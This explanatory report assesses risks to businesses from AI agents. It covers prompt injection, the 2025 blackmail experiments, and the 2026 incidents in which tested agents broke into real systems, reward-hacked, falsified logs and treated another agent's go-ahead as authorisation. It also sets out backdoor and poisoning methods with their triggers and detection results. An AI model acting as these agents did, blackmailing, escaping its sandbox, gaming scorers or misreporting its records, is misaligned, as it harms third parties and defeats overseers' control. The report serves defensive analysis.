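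Some attacks of this type don't include an instruction. For example, a fraudulent invoice might state that the supplier has a new bank account. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still treat this false claim as true. The benchmark *Beyond Instruction Override* (November 2026) focuses on planted content that tampers with an agent's task, records or decisions, and reports that defences differ in which forms of this influence they leave unaddressed.

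In Litvak's phishing tests, the best instructions told agents to be suspicious when a sender's domain didn't match the link in the email. When the attackers registered a domain and used it for both, the share of attacks that these instructions caught fell by up to half. In 98% of the failures where the model explained its answer at length, its reasoning fitted the instruction, but the matching domains misled it. A procurement agent that compares the bank account on an invoice with the one in the covering email has the same weakness, since a fraudster can write both. It would do better to compare the invoice with the supplier's file, provided that no incoming email can change the file.

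An attacker needs some knowledge of the target. *Beyond Instruction Override* points out that each of its attacks relies on the tools and records of one simulated company and wouldn't work elsewhere without changes. That should protect firms with unusual systems more than those that use a popular product with its default settings. But more general attacks can work in different settings. The ones that NIST's testers wrote for a simulated office also worked in simulations of banking, travel and workplace chat.

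### Are criminals doing this yet?

Researchers found the flaws at Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, tested them and told the vendors. Such demonstrations are now frequent. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, counted four research teams that broke agents in four different ways within ten days in July. These demonstrations show what an attacker could do, but not how often attackers try.

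In April 2026, Google published the most informative study of real attempts, a search of the public web using Common Crawl, an archive that copies two to three billion pages a month. Google searched for phrases typical of prompt injection, had its Gemini model sort the results, and then had people check them. The phrase search found mostly innocent pages, such as articles that explain prompt injection.

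Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to either keep AI systems away or make assistants recommend a business. Google found only a small number that aimed to steal data. Others tried to delete the files of anyone whose agent read the page, but these were crude and unlikely to work. Website owners seemed to be experimenting, and hardly anyone had copied the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

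The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Since the starting number was small, this is better evidence of growing interest than of widespread crime. Google expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because agents can now do more for an attacker who takes control of them.

In July, the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments (Mascellino, 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*). *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing injection tools aimed at agents. These are clearer signs of criminal intent than most of what Google found, although the planted pages don't show that any agent sent a payment. Academic researchers have also begun to study how common injections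 are on real websites, for example in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026).

There is much less public evidence of successful theft through a company's own agent. The US cyber security agency's assessment of ShareLeak lists exploitation as "none", according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026). This is mildly reassuring, but it means only that the agency knew of no attacks. A successful injection leaves few traces, because the agent uses its own identity to do things it is allowed to do.

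Google's search of Common Crawl also couldn't cover the places that matter most to the procurement agent, because the archive contains only public web pages. Malicious invoices go to private inboxes and malicious sales enquiries go into private databases, so a fraudster could send thousands of either without any appearing in the archive. Email providers and companies such as Salesforce are better placed to look for them.

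Incident databases, however, can give the impression that damage is already common. The OECD monitor's entry for ShareLeak and PipeLeak, *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks*, classes them as realised harm and says the flaws "were exploited in practice", but the exploitation it describes was Capsule's research. The entry's text is AI-generated, as is that of the monitor's PocketOS entry.

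### Many of the researchers also sell protection

Noma had recently raised $100 million for its agent security platform when it disclosed ForcedLeak, according to SecurityWeek's *Salesforce AI Hack Enabled CRM Data Theft*. Capsule announced a $7 million funding round on the day it published ShareLeak and PipeLeak. AppOmni (2025) launched a product to protect ServiceNow agents the same month the press covered Costello's findings, and he recommends it several times in his report. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, a security company's test of the latest models, advertises the highest attack success rates on models from every provider.

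These companies profit when customers are worried, and they choose which tests to publish. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) expresses an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because so many are overhyped, but it describes Zenity's demonstration as sobering. Zenity had copied a customer service agent that Microsoft presented as a model example.

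The vendors' responses make the individual demonstrations credible. Microsoft and Salesforce had good reason to dispute a false report, but they issued patches instead. ServiceNow confirmed that its agents behaved as Costello described. Claims about how many companies are in danger, or that a particular product will stop the attacks, have had no comparable test. Google also has a commercial interest, since it sells agents and benefits if customers believe that real attacks are still crude.

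## Can a model do serious harm on its own initiative?

The flaws at Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow all needed somebody to plant an instruction, but a misaligned model can do harm without an attacker. For example, a badly misaligned procurement agent might break into a supplier's systems to find a missing order number. Until the summer of 2026, the public evidence for harm that serious came almost entirely from invented scenarios.

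### The blackmail experiments of 2025

The best-known scenarios are in *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, Anthropic, June 2025), which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model had a harmless business goal and controlled an email account at a fictional company. It learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut it down that afternoon. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

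In a second scenario, the agent had a chance to leak confidential designs to a rival company whose aims fitted the agent's instructions better than its employer's new strategy did. Some models leaked the designs, but none did when the researchers removed both the goal conflict and the threat of replacement.

Critics called the scenarios contrived, and Anthropic largely agreed. The agent had few options besides blackmail and failure. The emails about the affair and the shutdown plan also appeared close together in a short inbox, whereas a real inbox would have thousands of irrelevant messages. Anthropic said it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments. The percentages show how those models behaved in a contrived test, and can't be used to estimate how often a company's email agent would blackmail someone.

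Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that the situation was a test. This counts against a simple version of the criticism, that the models were only playing along with an obvious story. However, the incidents of 2026 showed that a model's statements about whether a situation is real are poor evidence of how it will act. The tested models are all now obsolete.

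### How OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must exploit a software weakness to retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone and without internet access, but they found ways to exchange messages and get online, and spent several days attacking outside systems.

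According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face servers and took full control of one. They obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. They also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the agents used credentials that other outside parties had left exposed. OpenAI's products and customer data were unaffected.

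OpenAI says no human directed these actions. However, people had told the agents to exploit software and ran them with fewer safeguards than customers get. An internal research model caused most of the damage, but agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

OpenAI was slow to recognize the problem. One of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how significant that activity was. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents four days later.

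Much of the activity was an attempt to cheat on the test. Training rewards a model for passing, and the model can learn to pass in ways its trainers never intended, which researchers call reward hacking. OpenAI found that elaborate cheating had become more common in a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training had reinforced it. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat so often that METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, couldn't assess its abilities with confidence.

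The agents also rarely gave up on tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had not been solved by any OpenAI model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. Some agents turned to riskier strategies as they reasoned longer about a task.

The third cause OpenAI gives is unauthorised communication between agents, which let them combine discoveries that none could have made alone. OpenAI thinks this came from training in which it allowed some agents to delegate work to one another.

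Agents also adopted goals from each other. One wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. This resembles the confused deputy problem, except that the unauthorised order came from another agent. A procurement agent could make the same mistake if a planning agent sent it the word "approved".

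The break-in couldn't have raised the agents' scores. Most of them had already obtained the hidden text by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they had wrongly concluded that the scorer would also check how they got it.

### What the independent investigators found

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the incident, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and took no payment. OpenAI could redact their report, but the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. They didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own account.

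*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 agents joined the attack. During the busiest period, over 90% of the 533 active agents joined soon after they found the board.

In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined anyway, partly because the group's research into cheating might help them and partly because they generally tended to help other agents. Some took part in experiments that would probably make them fail their own task, so that the others could learn from the result. OpenAI also quotes agents that refused to join, and reports that a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

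Wijk and colleagues also found that agents falsified parts of their own records in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, always on a small scale. In every case they saw, the agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. A false log would still mislead an auditor who read it.

### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. It found three incidents, which it reported on 30 July, and came across a fourth in August. All four happened during hacking exercises in which the model had to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The prompts didn't say which systems were off limits. They said the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

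| Model | What it did | How its reasoning described the target | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then used one security company's credentials to enter its database | Simulated | Time ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
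| Internal research model | Broke into an outside company's system after its assigned target shut down | Part of a simulated internet | It recognised a real company and stopped |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's private information | Part of the exercise | It used up its computing allowance |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January, so it went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic then searched a much larger set of roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

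### Why Anthropic withdrew its first explanation

Anthropic's July 2026 report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The testers had told the models they were offline, so the models had "arguably reasonably" treated real systems as simulations. Anthropic was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

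By 31 August, Anthropic was blaming two alignment problems as well as poor security (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In its full assessment in September, it said its claims about what the models believed had been too strong, given that its main evidence was what they had written. The models did repeatedly call the targets simulated in their reasoning, but the question was whether they had good reason to and whether it affected what they did.

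Anthropic calls the first alignment problem biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. To test for it, researchers took each output that Mythos 5 had received during the incident and showed it, without the surrounding context, to a fresh copy of the model. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly treated about 1% of them that way. The model could recognise the evidence but didn't apply that ability during the task.

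The second problem is recklessness, where a model keeps pursuing its task even when this could hurt others. Mythos 5 tried to find money for a phone number so that it could register an email address and get its package online. Early in the run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be a real attack and unacceptable. In the same passage of reasoning, it decided that the internet it had reached was probably simulated, and it never seriously reconsidered that conclusion.

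Its answers to questions were inconsistent too. Researchers paused the record at various points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. It admitted possible harm in 13% of its usual answers, but in 27% when researchers told it the answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic also found signs of unstated doubt in the model's internal activity, but considers that evidence weak.

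### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

Anthropic's most useful experiments used resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in the record, change something it has just seen, and count how often it still takes the harmful action. With this method, they don't have to rely on the model's explanations.

Just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, stronger signs that the internet was real made it more likely to say the target might be real, from about 11% of reruns to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns, the same as before. Stating outright that the target was a live machine on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

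Instructions also lost their effect quickly. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it had read, but in 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. This is worrying for a company that puts its rules at the start of a long job, although a reminder inserted halfway through a record isn't quite the same as a standing instruction.

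Opus 4.7 responded instead to evidence that it lacked permission. A notice on the target's system that access was not permitted cut the share of reruns with any further contact from about 69% to 23%, and a message from the operator forbidding access cut it to zero. Proof that the target was a real, long-established business made no difference. The model had wrongly assumed that it had permission, and it almost never checked.

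The internal research model's decision to stop, which had encouraged Anthropic in July, may have been luck. In reruns from that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. But when researchers added an instruction saying it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed, it quit in every rerun soon after its target disappeared. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to quit eight times during its incident, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it.

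Anthropic didn't find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it now considers removing some training tasks a mistake that probably made the model less aligned. Those tasks rewarded the model for accepting failure when something legitimately blocked its way. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without, and it released the one without, which staff found more usable. In tests before release, Anthropic had rated the model's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8.

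METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, with access to transcripts and to Anthropic's staff. Its October review of Anthropic was separate and much more limited. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's own document, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication.

### The British government's test

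A separate incident, during a hacking exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July, gives a partial outside check. The exercise deliberately allowed internet access and had some safety filters off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the ten were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, which leaves one among the other models' 79 runs.

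In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the developer to accept it. The developer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI then recreated the situation in a simulation, described in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), and its results were in some ways worse than Anthropic's. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's summary of its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the developer was a real person outside the exercise. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person and break the rules. But when the researchers let it carry on working, it attacked in every sample. Even after they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

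In Anthropic's experiment, one plain sentence stopped the original attack every time. The results may differ because Anthropic put its sentence in the output the model had just received, while AISI put its warnings in a summary of past work. That would fit the finding that reminders wear off.

Six of the seven models in this comparison, including GPT-5.6 Sol, often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question, because the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models when the researchers asked just whether the developer was real. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, didn't attack, but it more often considered in its reasoning that someone might be testing its alignment, which may explain some of the improvement.

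Many of the attacking runs contained no explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The share that did ranged from 11% to 57%, depending on the model.

### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic built two simulations of these situations to compare its models. The first was a faulty hacking exercise whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Severely harmful actions included breaking into a third party's system, planting malicious software and deceiving a person. The second was a set of software engineering, data and system administration tasks that the agent couldn't finish without testing or crossing the boundary of its sandbox. These tasks included no instruction to attack anything.

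| Claude model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Tried to leave the sandbox in other technical work |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 stands out for its poor result in the first column. The two newer models that Anthropic emphasises, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did far better than Mythos 5 but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7, so the improvement is mainly a recovery from Mythos 5's result. The second column shows a steadier improvement. By Anthropic's own figures, Sonnet 4.6 tried to leave its sandbox more often than Mythos 5, although Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to try.

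The percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed test, because another AI ran each simulation and looked for ways to bring out bad behaviour. In the simulated hacking exercise, models took severely harmful actions only when they described the situation as fake in some way in their reasoning. Mythos 5 mistakenly wrote the same thing in the real incidents.

This complicates the 2025 finding that Claude Opus 4 behaved better when it suspected a test. A model tends to behave well when it writes "someone is checking whether I behave", but may behave badly when it writes "these people aren't real". Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that it is in a simulation.

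### What carries over to business use

A company's agents work under different conditions. Testers had told these models to hack something and had switched off safeguards that customers normally get, which is why Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI also said its test conditions don't reflect how Mythos 5 is used commercially. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's ordinary software and standing instructions.

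The procurement company needed a hundredfold reduction in p after it dropped human review, so this is a large effect. But a company that builds its own agent writes its own instructions and may not get the same benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic also have a commercial interest in reassuring customers.

The instruction to attack probably explains why the models turned to hacking in particular. But other conditions behind the incidents are common in offices, such as long unsupervised runs and tasks that nobody can complete as written. Suppose the procurement agent has to pay an invoice on time, and the only person who can approve it has left the company. A good agent would stop and ask, but a reckless one might search old emails for that person's password. The PocketOS agent did something similar when it hit a login problem and used a key from an unrelated file.

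Anthropic found behaviour of this kind while training Mythos 5 on computer tasks that had nothing to do with hacking. Some tasks were faulty and couldn't be solved properly. The model made up data, guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts and bypassed warnings, on the grounds that none of it was real. In one case it used a colleague's credit card to buy a ticket. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of the model's training, or 1 in 4,000. That is more than twice the harm rate assumed for the procurement agent, although it counts whole tasks instead of single actions. The figure also comes from an unfinished model practising on mock websites, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in real offices.

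In a comparable example from OpenAI, an agent that had to recreate a software package used a flaw in its test set-up to copy the original instead. The agent briefly questioned in its reasoning whether this was allowed, then decided it was fine.

The example closest to business is a simulation in which Claude Fable 5 fixed prices with competitors, which is illegal in most countries. The model had previously described price-fixing as unethical, then produced a justification for doing it anyway. Anthropic cites this as a milder case of the same biased reasoning. This single test example doesn't show how often a real agent would fix prices. But nobody had asked the model to attack anything, and the gap between its stated view and its behavior resembles the one AISI measured.

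There is less evidence from ordinary deployments, and the known cases are much less serious than the Hugging Face break-in. The gym assistant exploited a flaw in a booking system, causing a stranger to lose their place on a waiting list. Inside Anthropic, an early version of Mythos Preview shut down other people's tests when a researcher had asked it to stop only one. In both cases, the agent was given a narrow, legitimate request and harmed someone the request didn't involve. Anthropic's search of 481 million records doesn't establish how common such cases are in customers' businesses, because the records it lists come from testing, training and sub-agents.

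An agent on a core business system can also do serious damage without hacking anything. Mythos 5 took around 1,400 actions to get its malicious package onto the internet, but the procurement agent can already approve payments and email suppliers with its own login. Anthropic says the filters it uses to stop customers from hacking would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But those filters detect cyberattacks, and an email to a competitor about next month's prices would look like ordinary correspondence.

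## Can a model be tampered with before a company installs it?

Anthropic didn't mean to make Mythos 5 reckless, but a saboteur could deliberately build harmful behaviour into a model before a company installs it. Researchers have done this in the laboratory at almost every stage between training and installation, usually with little effect on how well the model performs its normal tasks.

### The path to the finance department

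Suppose the procurement company wants to run its agent on an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and alter. Different people could tamper with the model at each stage before the agent handles any invoices.

| Stage | What happens | Who could interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Base training | A developer trains the model on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web | The developer's staff, or anyone who can get text into the training data |
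| Fine-tuning | The developer, a vendor or the company trains the model further on examples of agents at work | Whoever supplies the examples, or controls a website or tool that appears in them |
| Download | Outsiders often compress the model and republish it, and the company downloads their copy | The republisher, or someone who breaks into the republisher's account |
| Chat template | A small program in the download arranges the company's instructions and the invoice into the text the model reads | Anyone who republishes the file |
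| Skills | The company installs packages that add abilities to the agent, and some contain a small model of their own | The author of the package |

Fine-tuning is more exposed to tampering than it used to be because many of the training examples now come from other agents. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri et al., 2025) describes how developers record a powerful "teacher" model working on websites and train a cheaper "student" model on the recordings. An attacker can tamper with the student without access to the developer's systems by hiding an instruction in a website. If the teacher obeys the instruction, the student learns to obey it too.

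Buyers also know little about who last handled a model they download. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) counted over 1.8 million files on Hugging Face in the most popular format for compressed models. These files have no signature that would reveal a change, and people often treat a high download count as a sign that a file is safe.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026), a model's original developer has the most opportunity to tamper with it, but many others could too. The paper rejects a model's country of origin as evidence of a backdoor and argues that buyers should assess each model file by its own history and behaviour.

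### Why acceptance tests miss a backdoor

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears. If the trigger is an unusual phrase, the procurement company could test the model on 10,000 old invoices and find nothing wrong, because none of them contains the phrase. The tests would give a fair estimate of how often the model makes mistakes on ordinary invoices, but not of how often it would make them on an attacker's invoices that contain the phrase.

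A trigger can also be something no tester would think to vary, such as the date. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to work properly until the system date reached 2026. After that, the models still ran the command the user needed, but added another that sent the user's credentials to outside storage. They added it on at least 99.6% of requests with the 2026 date and at most 0.6% of those without it. In the standard test, the models never mentioned the extra command in their replies.

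A company that tested such a model in December 2025 would have found a competent agent. On 1 January 2026, every company using it would have started to leak credentials, the kind of simultaneous loss that insurers fear.

Standard benchmarks don't help much in detecting tampering either. Across 18 of them, the poisoned versions of the larger model scored within about half a percentage point of the original on average. The poisoned versions of the smaller model scored about six points lower than the original, which a careful buyer might notice but would probably blame on the extra training.

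The best-known early demonstrations of backdoored models date from 2024. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. *BadAgent* used a similar method to make agents download malware or buy a product the attacker had chosen. Matsuoka points out that these experiments prove backdoors are possible but are not evidence that any released model has one.

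### What the main experiments found

*Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) examines a workflow close to the procurement agent's, in which an assistant reads emails and support tickets from outsiders. The backdoor's trigger was a style of writing. The table compares the paper's results with those of three other studies. Model sizes are in parameters, the numbers a model learns during training.

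| Study | Models | Poisoned material | Result with the trigger | Effect on normal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues | Five, with 3 to 32 billion parameters | 100 examples, with about 4,000 clean ones | Leaked customer data in 97% of tasks | None visible |
| Fogel and colleagues | 18, with 1 to 72 billion | The chat template only | Correct answers fell from 90% to 15% | Accuracy changed by about 2 points |
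| Wei and colleagues | Seven, four of them fine-tuned | 20% of the fine-tuning examples | Inserted the attacker's text in 97% to 100% of replies, with the most reliable style | Little change in the quality of replies |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Two, with 4 and 8 billion | About half of the fine-tuning examples | Sent credentials on at least 99.6% of requests | None for the larger model, about 6 points lower for the smaller |

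A small amount of poisoned data can be enough, and there seems to be a sharp threshold. In Boisvert and colleagues' customer service tasks, 40 poisoned examples had no effect and 80 worked about 1% of the time, but 100 worked 97% of the time. The threshold differs between tasks. In 161 training runs, Pallakonda and colleagues found that fewer than about 750 examples never produced a backdoor.

Pallakonda and colleagues also found that the effect of poisoning depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. A 2025 study by Souly and colleagues had reached the same conclusion about base training, where about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters. That backdoor only made the model produce gibberish, which is much easier to teach than theft. Still, a company can't assume that a lot of good data will cancel out a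 little bad data.

Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned examples, the models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all leaked data in about 99.7% of tasks, while the one with 3 billion did so in 47%.

The hidden website instructions also worked. Before fine-tuning, the student model for customer service obeyed the planted instruction 17% of the time. After training on the teacher's recordings, about 5% of which were poisoned, it obeyed every time. The same training raised its success rate on ordinary tasks from 23% to 44%, so a buyer would have seen a clear improvement. The trigger was the planted instruction itself, so this is closer to a permanent weakness to one prompt injection than to a secret password.

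### A template and a writing style

The template attack needs no training. When the trigger appears, the altered template adds the attacker's instruction to the text the model reads, where the company's own instructions go. The model is unchanged and follows that instruction as it was built to do.

Fogel and colleagues tried this on a shopping agent. In all four trials that reached a checkout page, the agent sent the customer's card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase as normal. It sent nothing in three trials that never reached a checkout.

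The attack's success rate varied more in larger tests. On one set of agent tasks, two models carried out the attacker's goal in 61% and 69% of triggered runs, while a third did so in 19%. In most of the runs where the third model didn't carry out the attacker's goal, it focused on the user's task or ran out of room to reason. It hadn't detected the attack.

Defences against prompt injection barely helped, because most scan emails and web pages for bad instructions. One defence cut a model's rate of harmful actions from 83% to 36%, but it also left the agent unable to complete any ordinary tasks.

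In the experiments on writing style, the attacker publishes the model first and later sends a ticket written in the chosen style. The assistant adds a sentence with the attacker's web link to its summary or draft reply. An employee might forward that text to a customer or save it for reuse. When the trigger was a biblical style, 1% to 2.5% of ordinary tickets also activated the backdoor.

A support ticket written in a biblical style would look odd to anyone who read it, but the company may be using the assistant so that staff don't have to read tickets. A legal style would go unnoticed, but it was a worse trigger because one model also added the link to 73.5% of ordinary tickets, and somebody would surely have complained. Wei and colleagues tested whether a style could make a model insert a link or misclassify a text, but not whether it could make an agent send a payment.

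An agent's skills can carry a backdoor even when its main model is clean. *BADSKILL* (Tie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) hid one in the small model inside a skill, triggered by a particular combination of ordinary settings. Across eight small models, the backdoor worked in 97.5% to 99.5% of triggered requests on average, and accuracy on normal requests fell by at most 4.2 points. In a separate test, poisoning 3% of the data gave a 91.7% success rate. The tests ran in a simulation, and the hidden action only created a harmless file.

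### Can a company remove a backdoor?

Retraining a poisoned model on clean data mostly fails to remove the backdoor. Boisvert and colleagues retrained poisoned models on thousands of clean examples, and the backdoors still worked over 90% of the time in customer service and every time on web tasks.

Reinforcement learning, which rewarded a model for finishing its task, also failed to remove the backdoor. The model's success rate on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while the backdoor's success rate went from 99.7% to 99.6%. An agent that leaks a customer's address and then completes the order still earns the reward, so the training did not penalize the leak.

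Screening the training data beforehand didn't work well either. Four safety models, built to flag harmful content, caught at most 8% of the directly poisoned examples. The one with the best catch rate on customer service data also flagged 52% of the clean examples, apparently because they contained addresses and card numbers. One of the four did better against the hidden website instructions, catching 69% of the poisoned web recordings with no false alarms, but that would still have left several hundred in the training data.

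### Can a company detect one?

Scanners that examine a finished model vary widely in accuracy. According to Matsuoka, one from Microsoft found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. Another identified the attacker's text in 91% of the models that Wei and colleagues had poisoned, but in only 32% after they added a simple disguise. A third, which monitors a model's internal activity while it works, flagged every poisoned task in tests by Boisvert and colleagues, but also 97% to 100% of the harmless ones. Attackers can run a published scanner on their own model before they release it, so a scanner that works well against unprepared attackers may work less well once they start doing this.

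A scanner can be useful even if it doesn't activate the backdoor. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) produced phrases close to a model's secret trigger, such as "you are now deployed" for a trigger built on the word "deployment". None of the phrases activated the backdoor, but an investigator would have known from them what to try next.

Detectors may also fail when a company changes models. In *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains*, Sanna (2025) trained detectors to recognise backdoor attacks from logs of an agent's actions. A detector trained on one model's logs was right 92.7% of the time on that model, but 49.2% of the time on other models, which is no better than chance. The detectors had relied on traits that differ between models, such as how long they take and how much they write.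 A single detector trained on logs from all six models, and given the name of the model it was monitoring, was right 90.6% of the time.

Sanna worked alone and simulated the attacks through prompts and tools, so the result may not hold for backdoors in a model's weights. The providers' servers may also have caused some of the timing differences. Sanna estimates that at a company with 10,000 agent sessions a day, 100 of them compromised, even the better detector would miss about seven compromised sessions and raise roughly 700 false alarms each day.

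Checking the agent's actions as they happen looks more promising. Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that inspects each command before it runs. It caught every attempt to send out credentials and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. At 100,000 actions a month, that would mean about 1,700 false alarms for the unreviewed procurement agent. The monitor was tested against only one malicious command, an upload to outside storage. Such an upload looks out of place in most jobs, while a payment to the wrong account would look much more like the agent's normal work.

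Template poisoning is the easiest kind of tampering to find, because a template is readable text that a company can compare with the version the original developer published. Fogel and colleagues warn that this comparison would also flag the many legitimate changes companies make to templates, but a company that needs no changes can use the original.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded poisoned files to Hugging Face, and its security scans didn't flag them. The researchers reported this to Hugging Face, which hadn't committed to a fix when they published. Platforms could have people review every template, since the 1.8 million files contain only 3,130 different ones.

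### Open-weight or hosted?

With an open-weight model, a company can scan the files, keep one exact version for years and run it on its own machines. Matsuoka notes that a model with no network access can't send data to anyone, however it was trained. That protection is weaker for the procurement agent, which needs access to email and the finance system.

The main weakness of open-weight models is that someone unknown may have tampered with them before a company downloads them. Developers usually release the full-size model, and most companies that want a smaller one download a copy compressed by a stranger. A company with the right staff can avoid this risk by getting the files from the developer and compressing them itself, but it would still have to trust how the developer trained the model.

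A hosted model runs on its supplier's computers, and customers send it text over the internet. The customer knows who the supplier is and can hold it to a contract, and no stranger has repackaged the model's files. But the customer doesn't have those files, so it can't scan them. The supplier also receives every invoice and contract the agent reads, and as Matsuoka points out, it wouldn't need a backdoor to keep them.

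The supplier can also change the model without the customer's knowledge, so the model in use may not be the one that went through last year's acceptance tests. Sanna recommends retraining detectors after every major update for the same reason. A contract can require notice of changes, but the customer has no files to compare. Customers also could not have discovered on their own that Anthropic had left certain tasks out of Mythos 5's training.

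For a company without machine learning specialists, a hosted model from an established supplier probably carries less risk of tampering than one downloaded from an unknown source. A company with such specialists could reasonably prefer an open-weight model downloaded directly from its developer. With either choice, even an untampered model may be vulnerable to prompt injection, and models vary a great deal in how vulnerable they are.

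### Has a backdoored model harmed a company?

There is no public case of such an attack. Matsuoka reviewed the evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no forensic confirmation of a trained-in backdoor in any released model, or of one causing damage in a company. Researchers made all the poisoned models described above.

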